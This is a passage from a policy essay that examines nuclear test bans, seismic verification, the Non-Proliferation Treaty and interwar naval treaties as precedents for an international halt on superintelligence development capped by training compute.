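The constant a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, since the logarithm of 1 is zero, and it depends mainly on the local rock. The constant b sets how fast the signal grows with yield. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) gives a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, and a = 3.92 and b = 0.81 for hard rock at the American site in Nevada.

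A test at the treaty limit of 150 kilotons in Semipalatinsk has a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(150), or 6.08. A tester can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, where most of the energy goes into compressing the air instead of breaking rock. Seismologists call this decoupling. The largest reduction on record cut the seismic waves about 70-fold, which lowers the magnitude by log₁₀(70), or 1.85.

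| Explosion | Semipalatinsk | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 4.45 | 3.92 |
| 150 kilotons | 6.08 | 5.68 |
| 1 kiloton, muffled 70-fold | 2.60 | 2.07 |

The gap between the two sites caused years of trouble. If the Soviet Union tested at exactly 150 kilotons and an American analyst applied the Nevada constants to the resulting magnitude of 6.08, the estimated yield would be about 470 kilotons, three times the limit. Studies in the early 1970s had shown this gap, but the US government refused to accept their conclusions. Even with the right constants, an error of 0.2 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of 1.8, so seismologists could show that the Soviet Union was roughly within the limit but could not prove that a particular test had stayed below it.

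The same gap had confused the Geneva talks. In 1960 Soviet delegates reported that 660 tons of chemical explosive had shaken the ground as strongly as a five-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. Albert Latter, an American physicist who had helped develop the theory of muffled tests, rejected the claim because the Soviets gave no supporting details. Khalturin and colleagues consider the Soviet claim understandable, now that seismologists know how the two sites differ.

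The two governments solved the problem by letting each other measure tests on site. In 1988 American scientists measured a Soviet test in Kazakhstan and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. New protocols in 1990 let each side do this for the other's larger tests. The scientists bury a cable near the bomb and calculate the yield from how fast the shock wave crushes it. The treaty came into force on 11 December 1990, seven weeks after the last Soviet test.

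### Hiding a test

For about fifty years, opponents of a complete ban have argued that muffled tests would make it impossible to verify. The evidence for this is thin. According to an appendix in the National Research Council study, the 70-fold reduction in seismic waves comes from a single American test in 1966, of only 0.38 kilotons, in a salt cavity in Mississippi. In 1976 the Soviet Union set off an explosion of 8 to 10 kilotons in a cavity 74 metres across. The cavity reduced the waves only 12- to 15-fold, and stations as far away as Canada recorded the explosion.

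A country that cheated would also have to dig the cavity in secret. Fully muffling a five-kiloton explosion takes a cavity in salt about 73 metres wide and 900 metres underground. Dissolving the salt takes about seven cubic metres of fresh water for every cubic metre removed, and the country would then have to dispose of the brine. Hard rock is worse for hiding a test because it cracks and may leak radioactive gas. The study's seismologists concluded that countries of concern to the United States could not credibly hide tests of 1 to 10 kilotons in this way. They thought a careful cheat would stay below half a kiloton in hard rock.

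Mine blasts offer less cover for a secret nuclear test than seismologists feared in the early 1990s. Industrial countries set off so much explosive that seismologists expected thousands of suspicious signals a year, but Khalturin and colleagues put the true number about a hundred times lower. Miners fire their charges in sequence to break up rock, which shakes the ground far less than setting them all off at once.

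### A complete ban that is not in force

The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in September 1996. It prohibits all nuclear explosions, whatever their size or purpose, but it can't come into force until 44 named countries with nuclear technology have ratified it. Nine have not, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. The list of 44 was meant to ensure that no important state stayed outside the treaty, but it also allows any one of them to keep the treaty from coming into force.

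The treaty's monitoring network already operates, although the treaty is not in force. *The International Monitoring System*, a page from the CTBTO, the Vienna body preparing for the treaty's entry into force, describes a planned network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. About 90% of these facilities are running. Some stations record seismic waves, some detect sound in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

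North Korea carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and the monitoring network detected all of them. Only about 60% of the network was complete at the first test, in October 2006, but 22 seismic stations recorded a magnitude of 4.1 and placed the test within an area of 880 square kilometres, the Arms Control Association reports. With the Semipalatinsk constants, that magnitude would imply a yield of about a third of a kiloton. A station at Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 kilometres away, later detected radioactive gas consistent with a North Korean test. Scoop's *CTBTO Vs. System To Monitor Nuclear Test Ban* quotes the organisation's head, Tibor Tóth, who had chaired the failed talks on inspecting biological laboratories, calling the test "a validation of the verification system".

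Detection did not prove what happened on the ground, because the treaty's on-site inspections cannot begin until it is in force. Very small explosions are also a problem. The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, and the National Research Council found some dispute over whether Russia considers tests legal if their yield is no more than the equivalent of 100 kilograms of explosive. Without access to the Russian and Chinese sites, outsiders cannot use physical evidence to rule out such tests.

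### Designing weapons without explosions

The treaty allows weapons designers to run computer models, fire lasers at fusion fuel, and compress plutonium with explosives as long as no self-sustaining chain reaction follows. American laboratories have invested heavily in all three since their last nuclear explosive test in 1992. According to the National Research Council, by 2012 they could maintain the arsenal better than a 2002 study had expected. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), summarising the council's report, says the United States has no technical reason to resume testing. Not everyone accepted the report, and *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Robinson, Foster and Scheber, 2012) presents the continuing disagreement among defence experts.

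Designers check their simulations against data from earlier explosions, so they can trust a new warhead only if it resembles a tested one. This limit on simulation matters for the comparison with AI. Because of the limit, France used a final series of tests in 1995 to validate a deliberately conservative "robust" design before signing the treaty. Within the limit, the United States still put a new low-yield version of an old warhead on its submarines around 2020, and China has greatly enlarged its arsenal after only 45 tests. The ban probably slowed the invention of new kinds of warhead, though by 1996 the main nuclear powers already had most of what they wanted.

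### Threats to resume testing

States have conducted more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, the head of the test-ban treaty organisation, Robert Floyd, told the General Assembly in August 2026. India, Pakistan and North Korea, which never signed the treaty, conducted all the tests since it opened for signature. The big powers have kept to the ban for about thirty years, although it does not legally bind them.

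That restraint came into doubt at the end of October 2025, when Donald Trump said he had ordered his officials to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that he gave the order to the Department of War, while the Department of Energy does the testing and constantly carries out tests without a nuclear explosion. Some officials seemed to think he meant missile tests. A few days later the energy secretary said that no nuclear explosions were planned. Trump also accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both deny.

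Vladimir Putin replied on 5 November 2025 that Russia would keep to the treaty but would respond in kind if the United States or another signatory tested. Maria Zakharova, his foreign ministry's spokeswoman, repeated this in September 2026 and called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium. The United States is working on detection, and Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reports that it set off ordinary explosives in a tunnel to learn to recognise muffled nuclear tests of the kind it accuses China of holding. As of autumn 2026, the last confirmed nuclear explosion was North Korea's in 2017.

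If the United States resumed full nuclear testing, its rivals might benefit most. Experts quoted in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) expect that other countries would follow and catch up on nuclear knowledge. The United States has conducted over 1,000 tests, more than all other countries combined. A test ban therefore protects the leading country's advantage, whereas a halt to AI would make the leader give up its lead.

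### A cap on yield and a cap on computation

Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton limit mainly to show that states accept numerical caps, which avoid disputes over vaguer wording. They say it hindered the development of larger warheads "at least somewhat". They would rather limit what an AI system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit computation instead, as "an available proxy". The two caps are alike in that both limit a proxy and both were exceeded by some of what the parties were already doing.

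Better design weakens caps on both warhead yield and training FLOP. The W88 shows one way around a yield limit, and more accurate missiles were another. Against a hardened target such as a missile silo, halving a warhead's miss distance is equivalent to raising its yield about eightfold. The treaty did not limit accuracy, so the superpowers could make their arsenals more dangerous while every test stayed legal. Better training methods would weaken a FLOP cap in the same way, and faster. Warhead designers were also approaching a physical limit of about six kilotons per kilogram of weapon, while nobody has found a similar limit for training methods.

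Scher and colleagues respond by proposing a ban on research into better methods, but the test bans weaken their case. Governments won support at home for each ban by promising the weapons laboratories more work. Kennedy offered underground tests, and the Clinton administration later offered supercomputers and lasers. Neither superpower ever agreed to a test ban that required closing its weapons laboratories.

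Nuclear tests and training runs differ even more in how easily they can be detected. A one-kiloton test is 1/150 of the 1974 limit, and the network can still detect it unless the tester muffles it. Training a model produces no seismic signal. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100 chips from outside. At 1,000 chips they are unsure, and below 100 they expect it to be quite difficult. But 1,000 H100s could reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days at full speed, or a little over three weeks at half speed. A cluster that outsiders might well miss could therefore break the central rule within a month. This is why a computation cap needs chip records and inspectors, which a ban on large explosions can do without.

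Because designers can't predict a yield exactly, the two governments also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches of the 1974 treaty a year would not count as violations. This added little danger, since a 160-kiloton test was hardly more dangerous than a 150-kiloton one. Nobody knows how much computation would produce a superintelligence, so Scher and colleagues set their cap well below the level they think dangerous. Whether a small breach of that cap would be safe depends on how good their guess is.

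## The nuclear nonproliferation regime

The test bans mostly restricted states that already had nuclear weapons, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty was meant to keep other states from getting them. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, came into force in March 1970 and now has about 190 members.

### The bargain of 1968

The treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only the countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Any other country can join only as a non-nuclear state, so India and Pakistan would have to disarm before joining.

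The five nuclear states promise not to pass nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. The other members promise never to make or acquire them, and let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return they keep the right to civil nuclear technology and can expect help with it. All members must "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The treaty first ran for 25 years, and in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

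The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require the five recognized nuclear powers to give up any existing weapons. Countries such as Sweden, West Germany and Japan gave up more, because they could have built a bomb and had thought about it. France and China did not join until 1992, and Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa also stayed out at first. Carl Robichaud, who directs nuclear-risk grants at Longview Philanthropy, calls the early treaty "more signal than barrier" in an essay for the magazine Asterisk, likening it to a white picket fence.

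### Accounting for uranium and plutonium

A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosion. Enrichment plants remove most of the uranium-238, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant has to extract it from the spent fuel. Inspectors therefore concentrate on these few kinds of plant.

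Their methods, known as safeguards, combine accounting, cameras, seals and inspections. Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it and check the books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material at a plant never match exactly, because every measurement has some error. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for one bomb. If a large reprocessing plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the error could be as large as 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs. Cameras and seals help make up for this error by showing whether anyone has moved material between inspectors' visits.

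### What Iraq's secret programme changed

Until the 1990s, inspectors in practice looked only at sites a state had declared. Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted inspections, but during the 1980s, while inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings on the same site. Special UN teams uncovered and destroyed Iraq's weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA also learned that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium.

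In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted the Additional Protocol, which tightened its rules. A state that accepts it must report much more, including its centrifuge factories and enrichment research. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and take swabs, which can pick up traces of uranium years after someone has cleaned a building. But the protocol is voluntary. About 140 states have it in force, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

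Even these rules leave enrichment and reprocessing legal. Robichaud points out that a member can obey every obligation and still come within "a screw's turn" of a weapon, and he thinks a patient cheater would probably succeed. Scher and colleagues accept a similar risk by allowing AI chips to stay in use.

Robichaud thinks advocates of AI rules should not despair if the first ones are weak, because the nuclear treaty was also weak at first. States needed three decades and two shocks, India's test in 1974 and the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, to strengthen it. His argument is reasonable for dangers that give warnings, but states could learn from the nuclear regime's failures only because none of them was fatal.

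### Export controls, guarantees and force

India made its 1974 bomb with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. That year a group of exporting countries agreed on a "trigger list" of items they would sell only under safeguards. The main exporters also began meeting in London to set common guidelines, and these meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Export controls made a bomb slower and more expensive to build, but they did not stop Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands. He used them to build Pakistan's enrichment plant and then sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, until Western intelligence agencies broke up his network in 2003 and 2004.

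Security guarantees reduced countries' desire for nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend its allies in Europe and Asia, and in return expected them not to acquire their own. The Soviet Union kept its Warsaw Pact allies from trying. India, Pakistan and Israel had no such protector, or none that they trusted enough.

Countries that cheated faced sanctions or attack. The UN imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and American laws of the late 1970s required the US to cut aid to countries that imported certain nuclear technology or tested a nuclear device. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Around 2009 the computer worm Stuxnet, reportedly built by the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges.

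These attacks had mixed results. Syria did not rebuild its reactor. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, finds that the 1981 raid on Iraq turned Saddam Hussein's vague interest in nuclear weapons into a secret weapons programme. It also finds that the raid forced his scientists onto a slower technical route.

### Nine nuclear states, not twenty

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were seven in 1975, counting Israel's undeclared weapons and India's single test. Today there are nine: Russia, the United States, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. They had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation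 talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

Kennedy's number was close to a worst case, so it makes the regime look better than a more careful forecast would. Robichaud cites research by Peter Lavoy, a former American security official, on the secret study behind it, in which Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, named eight states that might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had it by then, though India and South Africa built it later. So did Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on the list. Many other countries that could have built a bomb never tried, with or without a treaty, though forecasters of the time tended to assume that any country able to build one would.

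Other governments started and then stopped, for varied reasons.

| State | What it had | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Design work and plans for plutonium | Dropped the idea in the 1960s over cost, doubts about its military value and the American position |
| South Korea | A secret programme and a deal to buy a French reprocessing plant | Gave up the plant in 1976 under American pressure |
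| Taiwan | Reactors and secret reprocessing work | Stopped under American pressure in the 1970s and again in 1988, after an insider defected |
| Argentina and Brazil | Enrichment plants outside the treaty | Agreed to inspect each other in 1991, after civilian rule returned |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine | Soviet warheads on their soil | Sent them to Russia by 1996 in return for aid and security assurances |
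| Libya | Centrifuges and a bomb design from Khan | Gave them up in 2003 after secret talks with Britain and the United States |

Russia's invasions of Ukraine have since made such assurances look much less valuable.

### Five states that built the bomb anyway

**Israel** built its first bomb around 1967, before the treaty opened for signature, so strictly only three of the four nuclear states outside the original five count as failures of the treaty. France supplied Israel's reactor at Dimona. American scientists visited the reactor through most of the 1960s but missed the underground plant where Israel extracted plutonium. In 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding that Israel would neither test nor announce its weapons and that the United States would stop pressing it to sign the treaty.

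India refused to sign a treaty that gave a permanent privilege to China, which had beaten it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964. The United States imposed sanctions after India's 1998 tests but lifted most of them within a few years. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had formed because of India's first test, exempted India from the ban on civil nuclear sales.

**Pakistan** began its nuclear weapons programme after it lost a war to India in 1971. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, later its leader, had already said that Pakistanis would eat grass or leaves if that was what it took to get a bomb. The United States cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment work, but restored it in the early 1980s because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. It cut off aid again in 1990, after the Soviet army had left. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

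**South Africa** secretly built six nuclear bombs while it was outside the treaty and increasingly isolated over apartheid. President F. W. de Klerk began dismantling them in 1989, as the war in Angola wound down and the Soviet threat faded. The government joined the treaty in 1991, revealed the bombs in 1993 and let inspectors check its records. It is the only state to have built nuclear weapons and given all of them up.

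**North Korea** is the hardest case for defenders of the treaty because it was a member. It joined in 1985, but full inspections began only in 1992, and within months inspectors' samples showed that it had extracted more plutonium than it admitted. The IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites in February 1993. North Korea announced in March that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

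Inspectors had caught North Korea cheating early, but nobody had a good way to stop it. The Clinton administration considered bombing the country's reactor in 1994, but North Korean artillery could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul. The administration instead negotiated a freeze on plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two civil reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. In January 2003 North Korea left the treaty, claiming that it had to give only one more day's notice, and it tested a bomb in 2006. Sanctions have kept the country poor but have not disarmed it. In 2024 Russia, which was by then buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

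### Separating the treaty from other causes

The small number of nuclear states does not prove that the treaty worked. Governments that never wanted a bomb had little reason to refuse to sign, so members would look more restrained than outsiders even if the treaty changed nothing.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu used countries' records of joining treaties to estimate how willing each was to commit itself, then compared members and non-members of the NPT while allowing for that difference. Countries that had ratified the treaty were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is probably the best statistical evidence for the treaty, but the method can't measure leaders' private intentions, and the result depends on a few cases because only about two dozen countries have ever seriously pursued the bomb.

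Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) credits American pressure with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Miller compared countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, compiled a new list of American sanctions and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. Sanctions seldom stopped a weapons programme that was already under way. But after American laws of the late 1970s made the threat of sanctions credible, countries that depended on the United States for trade or protection were less likely to start one. Only isolated governments still tried, and sanctions had little effect on them. Counting only the cases where sanctions were imposed therefore makes them look like a failure, because it leaves out the countries they deterred.

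Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) uses a mathematical model to explain why the superpowers cooperated. In the model, two rival superpowers each have weaker allies. Either superpower might gain from letting an ally have the bomb, but both lose if the weapons spread on both sides, so each will restrain its own allies if it expects the other to do the same. Coe and Vaynman argue that Washington and Moscow did this from the 1960s, and that the regime served the two of them partly at the expense of everyone else. The model shows that such collusion made sense for the superpowers, but it can't show how many countries would have built a bomb without it.

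The three explanations are compatible. Robichaud lists guarantees, controls and pressure as causes but suspects that a shared norm against acquiring the bomb matters more than any of them. The effect of a norm is hard to separate from the other causes, since a government that fears sanctions and one that thinks the bomb is wrong behave alike. Miller's result is the most discouraging for a halt to superintelligence, because the United States and China depend far less on any country that could punish them than South Korea did on Washington.

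### A clean record or a cartel

Defenders of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can say that no country has built a nuclear weapon while a member, apart from the five the treaty allows to have them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, South Africa joined after disarming, and North Korea left before its first test.

Critics call this a technicality. North Korea made plutonium while it was a member and then left. Iraq broke the treaty as a member and might have had a bomb within a few years if it had not invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. The distinction still has some value because withdrawal is public and gives other states warning. They had more than three years between North Korea's withdrawal and its first test, but failed to prevent the test.

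The more serious criticism is that the regime was a cartel. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the treaty together, and it required them to give up nothing important. Their promise to disarm did little to restrain them. By Robichaud's figure, they still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended, and later cuts came mainly from separate treaties between the two. On this reading, the NPT shows that strong states can stop weaker ones from getting what the strong already have. It would then be weak evidence on whether a halt to superintelligence could work, because the strongest states would have to stop first.

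The cartel reading explains the superpowers' behaviour well but leaves out what other states wanted. In 1958 Ireland began the campaign at the UN for a nonproliferation treaty. Latin American governments wrote a nuclear weapons ban for their region in 1967, a year before the NPT, and all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined. Like the superpowers, these governments did not want a regional arms race. So part of the regime rests on restraint among equals, which is closer to what a halt would need. But none of these countries had the weapon they were giving up, and most were not close to having it.

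The nuclear states' conduct at the latest review conference, held in New York in April and May 2026, fits the cartel reading. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that all five worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, though they disagreed on almost everything else. According to Geo News, the deletions included a call for Russia and the United States to negotiate a successor to New START, their last arms treaty, which expired in February 2026.

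The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed text. The main obstacle was a sentence that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on it. Iran rejected it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Negotiators had also dropped passages on North Korea and on the Russian-occupied Ukrainian nuclear plant at Zaporizhzhia, apparently to satisfy Russia.

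The 2026 review conference failed, as did those of 2015 and 2022, and three had never failed in a row before. The treaty remains in force and inspections do not depend on a conference text, so some observers conclude that the failures matter little. Hassan Elbahtimy, who followed the last day in New York, calls that argument "self-soothing" in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* and says that a treaty's strength comes from its members' continued acceptance of it. He also noticed that by the end many of the treaty's traditional supporters were indifferent to the weakened draft. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the war in Iran and the nuclear states' refusal to talk seriously about disarmament. The next review conference is in 2031.

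### The strikes on Iran and the missing uranium

Iran joined the treaty at the start and has always said its programme is peaceful. In 2002 an opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz, and years of inspections, sanctions and talks followed. A 2015 deal limited Iran to enriching uranium to 3.67%, enough for a power station, in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, although inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to its main limits. In 2021 Iran began enriching to 60%.

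Before the first strikes in June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. At that purity, the stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for roughly ten bombs by the IAEA's benchmark of 25 kilograms each. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to around 90%, but getting there from 60% takes little further work because the centrifuges have already removed more than 99% of the unwanted uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, while uranium enriched to 60% has only two for every three.

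On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States soon joined. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known enrichment plants and ended inspectors' access to them. On the day the bombing began, inspectors had been due to make their first visit to a fourth plant, at Isfahan, which Iran had just declared. According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, the IAEA still does not know the plant's exact location.

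Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told its board in November 2025 that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites (IAEA, 2025). The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News, lists the Bushehr power station, visited in September 2026, as the only site inspected since June 2025, which appears to conflict with Grossi's statement. Either way, inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites.

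In September 2026 the IAEA board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Russia, China and Niger voted against (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Because Russia and China can veto any penalty, Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the vote "an exercise in futility" (Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026).

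Two months later the agency reported that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. On 18 November Grossi said, in remarks carried by the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, that the agency could not say where the material was or what had happened to it. By then its inspectors had been unable to track the enriched uranium for about 18 months. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms of the 60% stock survived at one site, but nobody can account for the material without measuring what is there.

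Bombing has therefore set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium but made it much harder to know what Iran is doing with the uranium it has. Supporters of the strikes can reply that inspections had not stopped Iran from coming close to a weapon, and that Iran can't enrich uranium with destroyed centrifuges. Whether the setback was worth the loss of information depends on how many centrifuges Iran has hidden and what its new leaders want, and inspectors can't determine either from outside.

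As of late November 2026, Iran was refusing inspectors access to the bombed sites. Its deputy foreign minister said they would have to wait until the war ended permanently, and suggested the inspectors wanted to see how well American weapons had worked. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

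*Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026), by the state broadcaster Press TV, reports growing calls in Iran to leave the treaty, including from the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader. Grossi said Iran had a sovereign right to leave but that doing so would be unwise. Iranians who favour leaving can point out that North Korea left, built a bomb and has not been attacked, whereas Iran stayed in and was bombed twice.

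## Limits that great powers tried to put on themselves

Agreements in which rival powers limited their own weapons are closer precedents for a halt to superintelligence than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because a halt would also have to bind the strongest states. Most of those agreements collapsed in a war or ended within a few decades.

### Balloons, gas and bullets

Tsar Nicholas II of Russia called a peace conference at The Hague in 1899, partly because his government could not afford to match its rivals' new artillery. The delegates failed to agree on limits to armies or military budgets, but they adopted declarations against bombs dropped from balloons, shells meant only to spread asphyxiating gas, and bullets that expand in the body. The declarations provided for no inspectors or penalties, and applied only in wars among countries that had accepted them.

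The balloon ban ran for five years. An American delegate, Captain William Crozier, had asked for the time limit. He argued that existing balloons could not hit a target, but that an accurate flying machine might one day shorten a war. A second conference renewed the ban in 1907, four years after the first aeroplane flight, but Germany and France did not sign the renewal. Both accepted a separate rule against bombarding undefended towns, which gave little protection because a city with guns around it could count as defended. In August 1914 a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège and killed nine civilians. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) count 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids on Britain during the war, with about 1,400 people killed.

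The gas declaration failed partly because of its wording. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry the gas to the French and British lines. When the Allies protested, Germany answered that the declaration covered only gas in projectiles, although its artillery had already fired irritant shells twice, without effect. Britain copied the method within months, and soon both sides were firing gas shells. Fear also played a part, since Germany knew that France had tried tear gas grenades, and American newspapers had wrongly reported that the French had a poison gas shell.

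Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a ban on a new weapon is more likely to succeed if it forbids a purpose rather than technical details, because nobody can foresee those details. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids a purpose, which makes it hard to inspect. MIRI's cap on training computation specifies a technical detail, as the gas declaration did.

Armies have mostly kept to the ban on expanding bullets, even though police forces and hunters use them routinely. Armies gave up little by complying, because an ordinary rifle bullet is good enough for war.

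### Quotas for battleships

By 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning battleships that strained their budgets. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 capped each country's total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. New ships of either type could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and the five countries agreed to build almost none for ten years.

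These totals were below what the navies already had, so the treaty required them to give up ships. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*, a set of slides on naval history, puts the tonnage to be scrapped at more than 1.6 million, which makes sense only if it includes unfinished ships. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan agreed to the smaller share because moderates feared the cost of an arms race and Katō Tomosaburō, who led the delegation, saw that the Americans would have to shrink a fleet that threatened Japan. The Japanese navy had wanted 70% of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers were reading the delegation's telegrams and knew that Tokyo would settle for 60%. In return, Britain and the United States promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific.

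The treaty had no inspectors, and Scharre and Lamberth suggest that the parties expected to be able to see battleships under construction without them. Outsiders could count ships fairly well but had more trouble judging their size. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* had to stop at Gibraltar for repairs, and British officers there found that it was well over the treaty's weight limit. Britain did not make an issue of it.

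Navies spent their money on ships that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 still allowed. The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons each but did not limit their number, so all five signatories built cruisers at or near the maximum size. It also let the United States and Japan turn some unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers. The Japanese conversions *Akagi* and *Kaga* later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

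Talks on capping the smaller ships failed in 1927, largely because Britain and the United States disagreed about cruisers. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 then capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines for Britain, the United States and Japan, and extended the pause in battleship building to 1936. France and Italy did not accept the new caps. Japan won equality in submarines and close to 70% of the American total in the smaller ships, but many of its naval officers thought the terms humiliating. A nationalist shot the prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, that November, and he died of the wound the next year. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of a second London conference because the other powers would not grant it equality.

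Britain, France and the United States signed a further treaty without Japan. It limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 if any of the Washington powers had not accepted it by April 1937. Japan refused. Britain had already committed to 14-inch guns for its next class of battleships, while the Americans were able to switch to 16. Later that year Japan laid down the *Yamato*, a ship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns, and screened the shipyard so well that Western navies learned the ship's true size only around the end of the war.

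The naval treaties held back battleship building for about 14 years and saved their members a great deal of money. But they fixed a ranking that Japan came to resent, and a halt could cause similar resentment. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their draft agreement. Chinese negotiators might instead object that a halt would preserve that lead, because both countries would keep their existing chips and models, and the United States has more chips and stronger models. A clause like the one that raised the treaties' gun limit if a rival stayed out would not help, since no country would be safer for building its own superintelligence in reply.

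### The Baruch Plan

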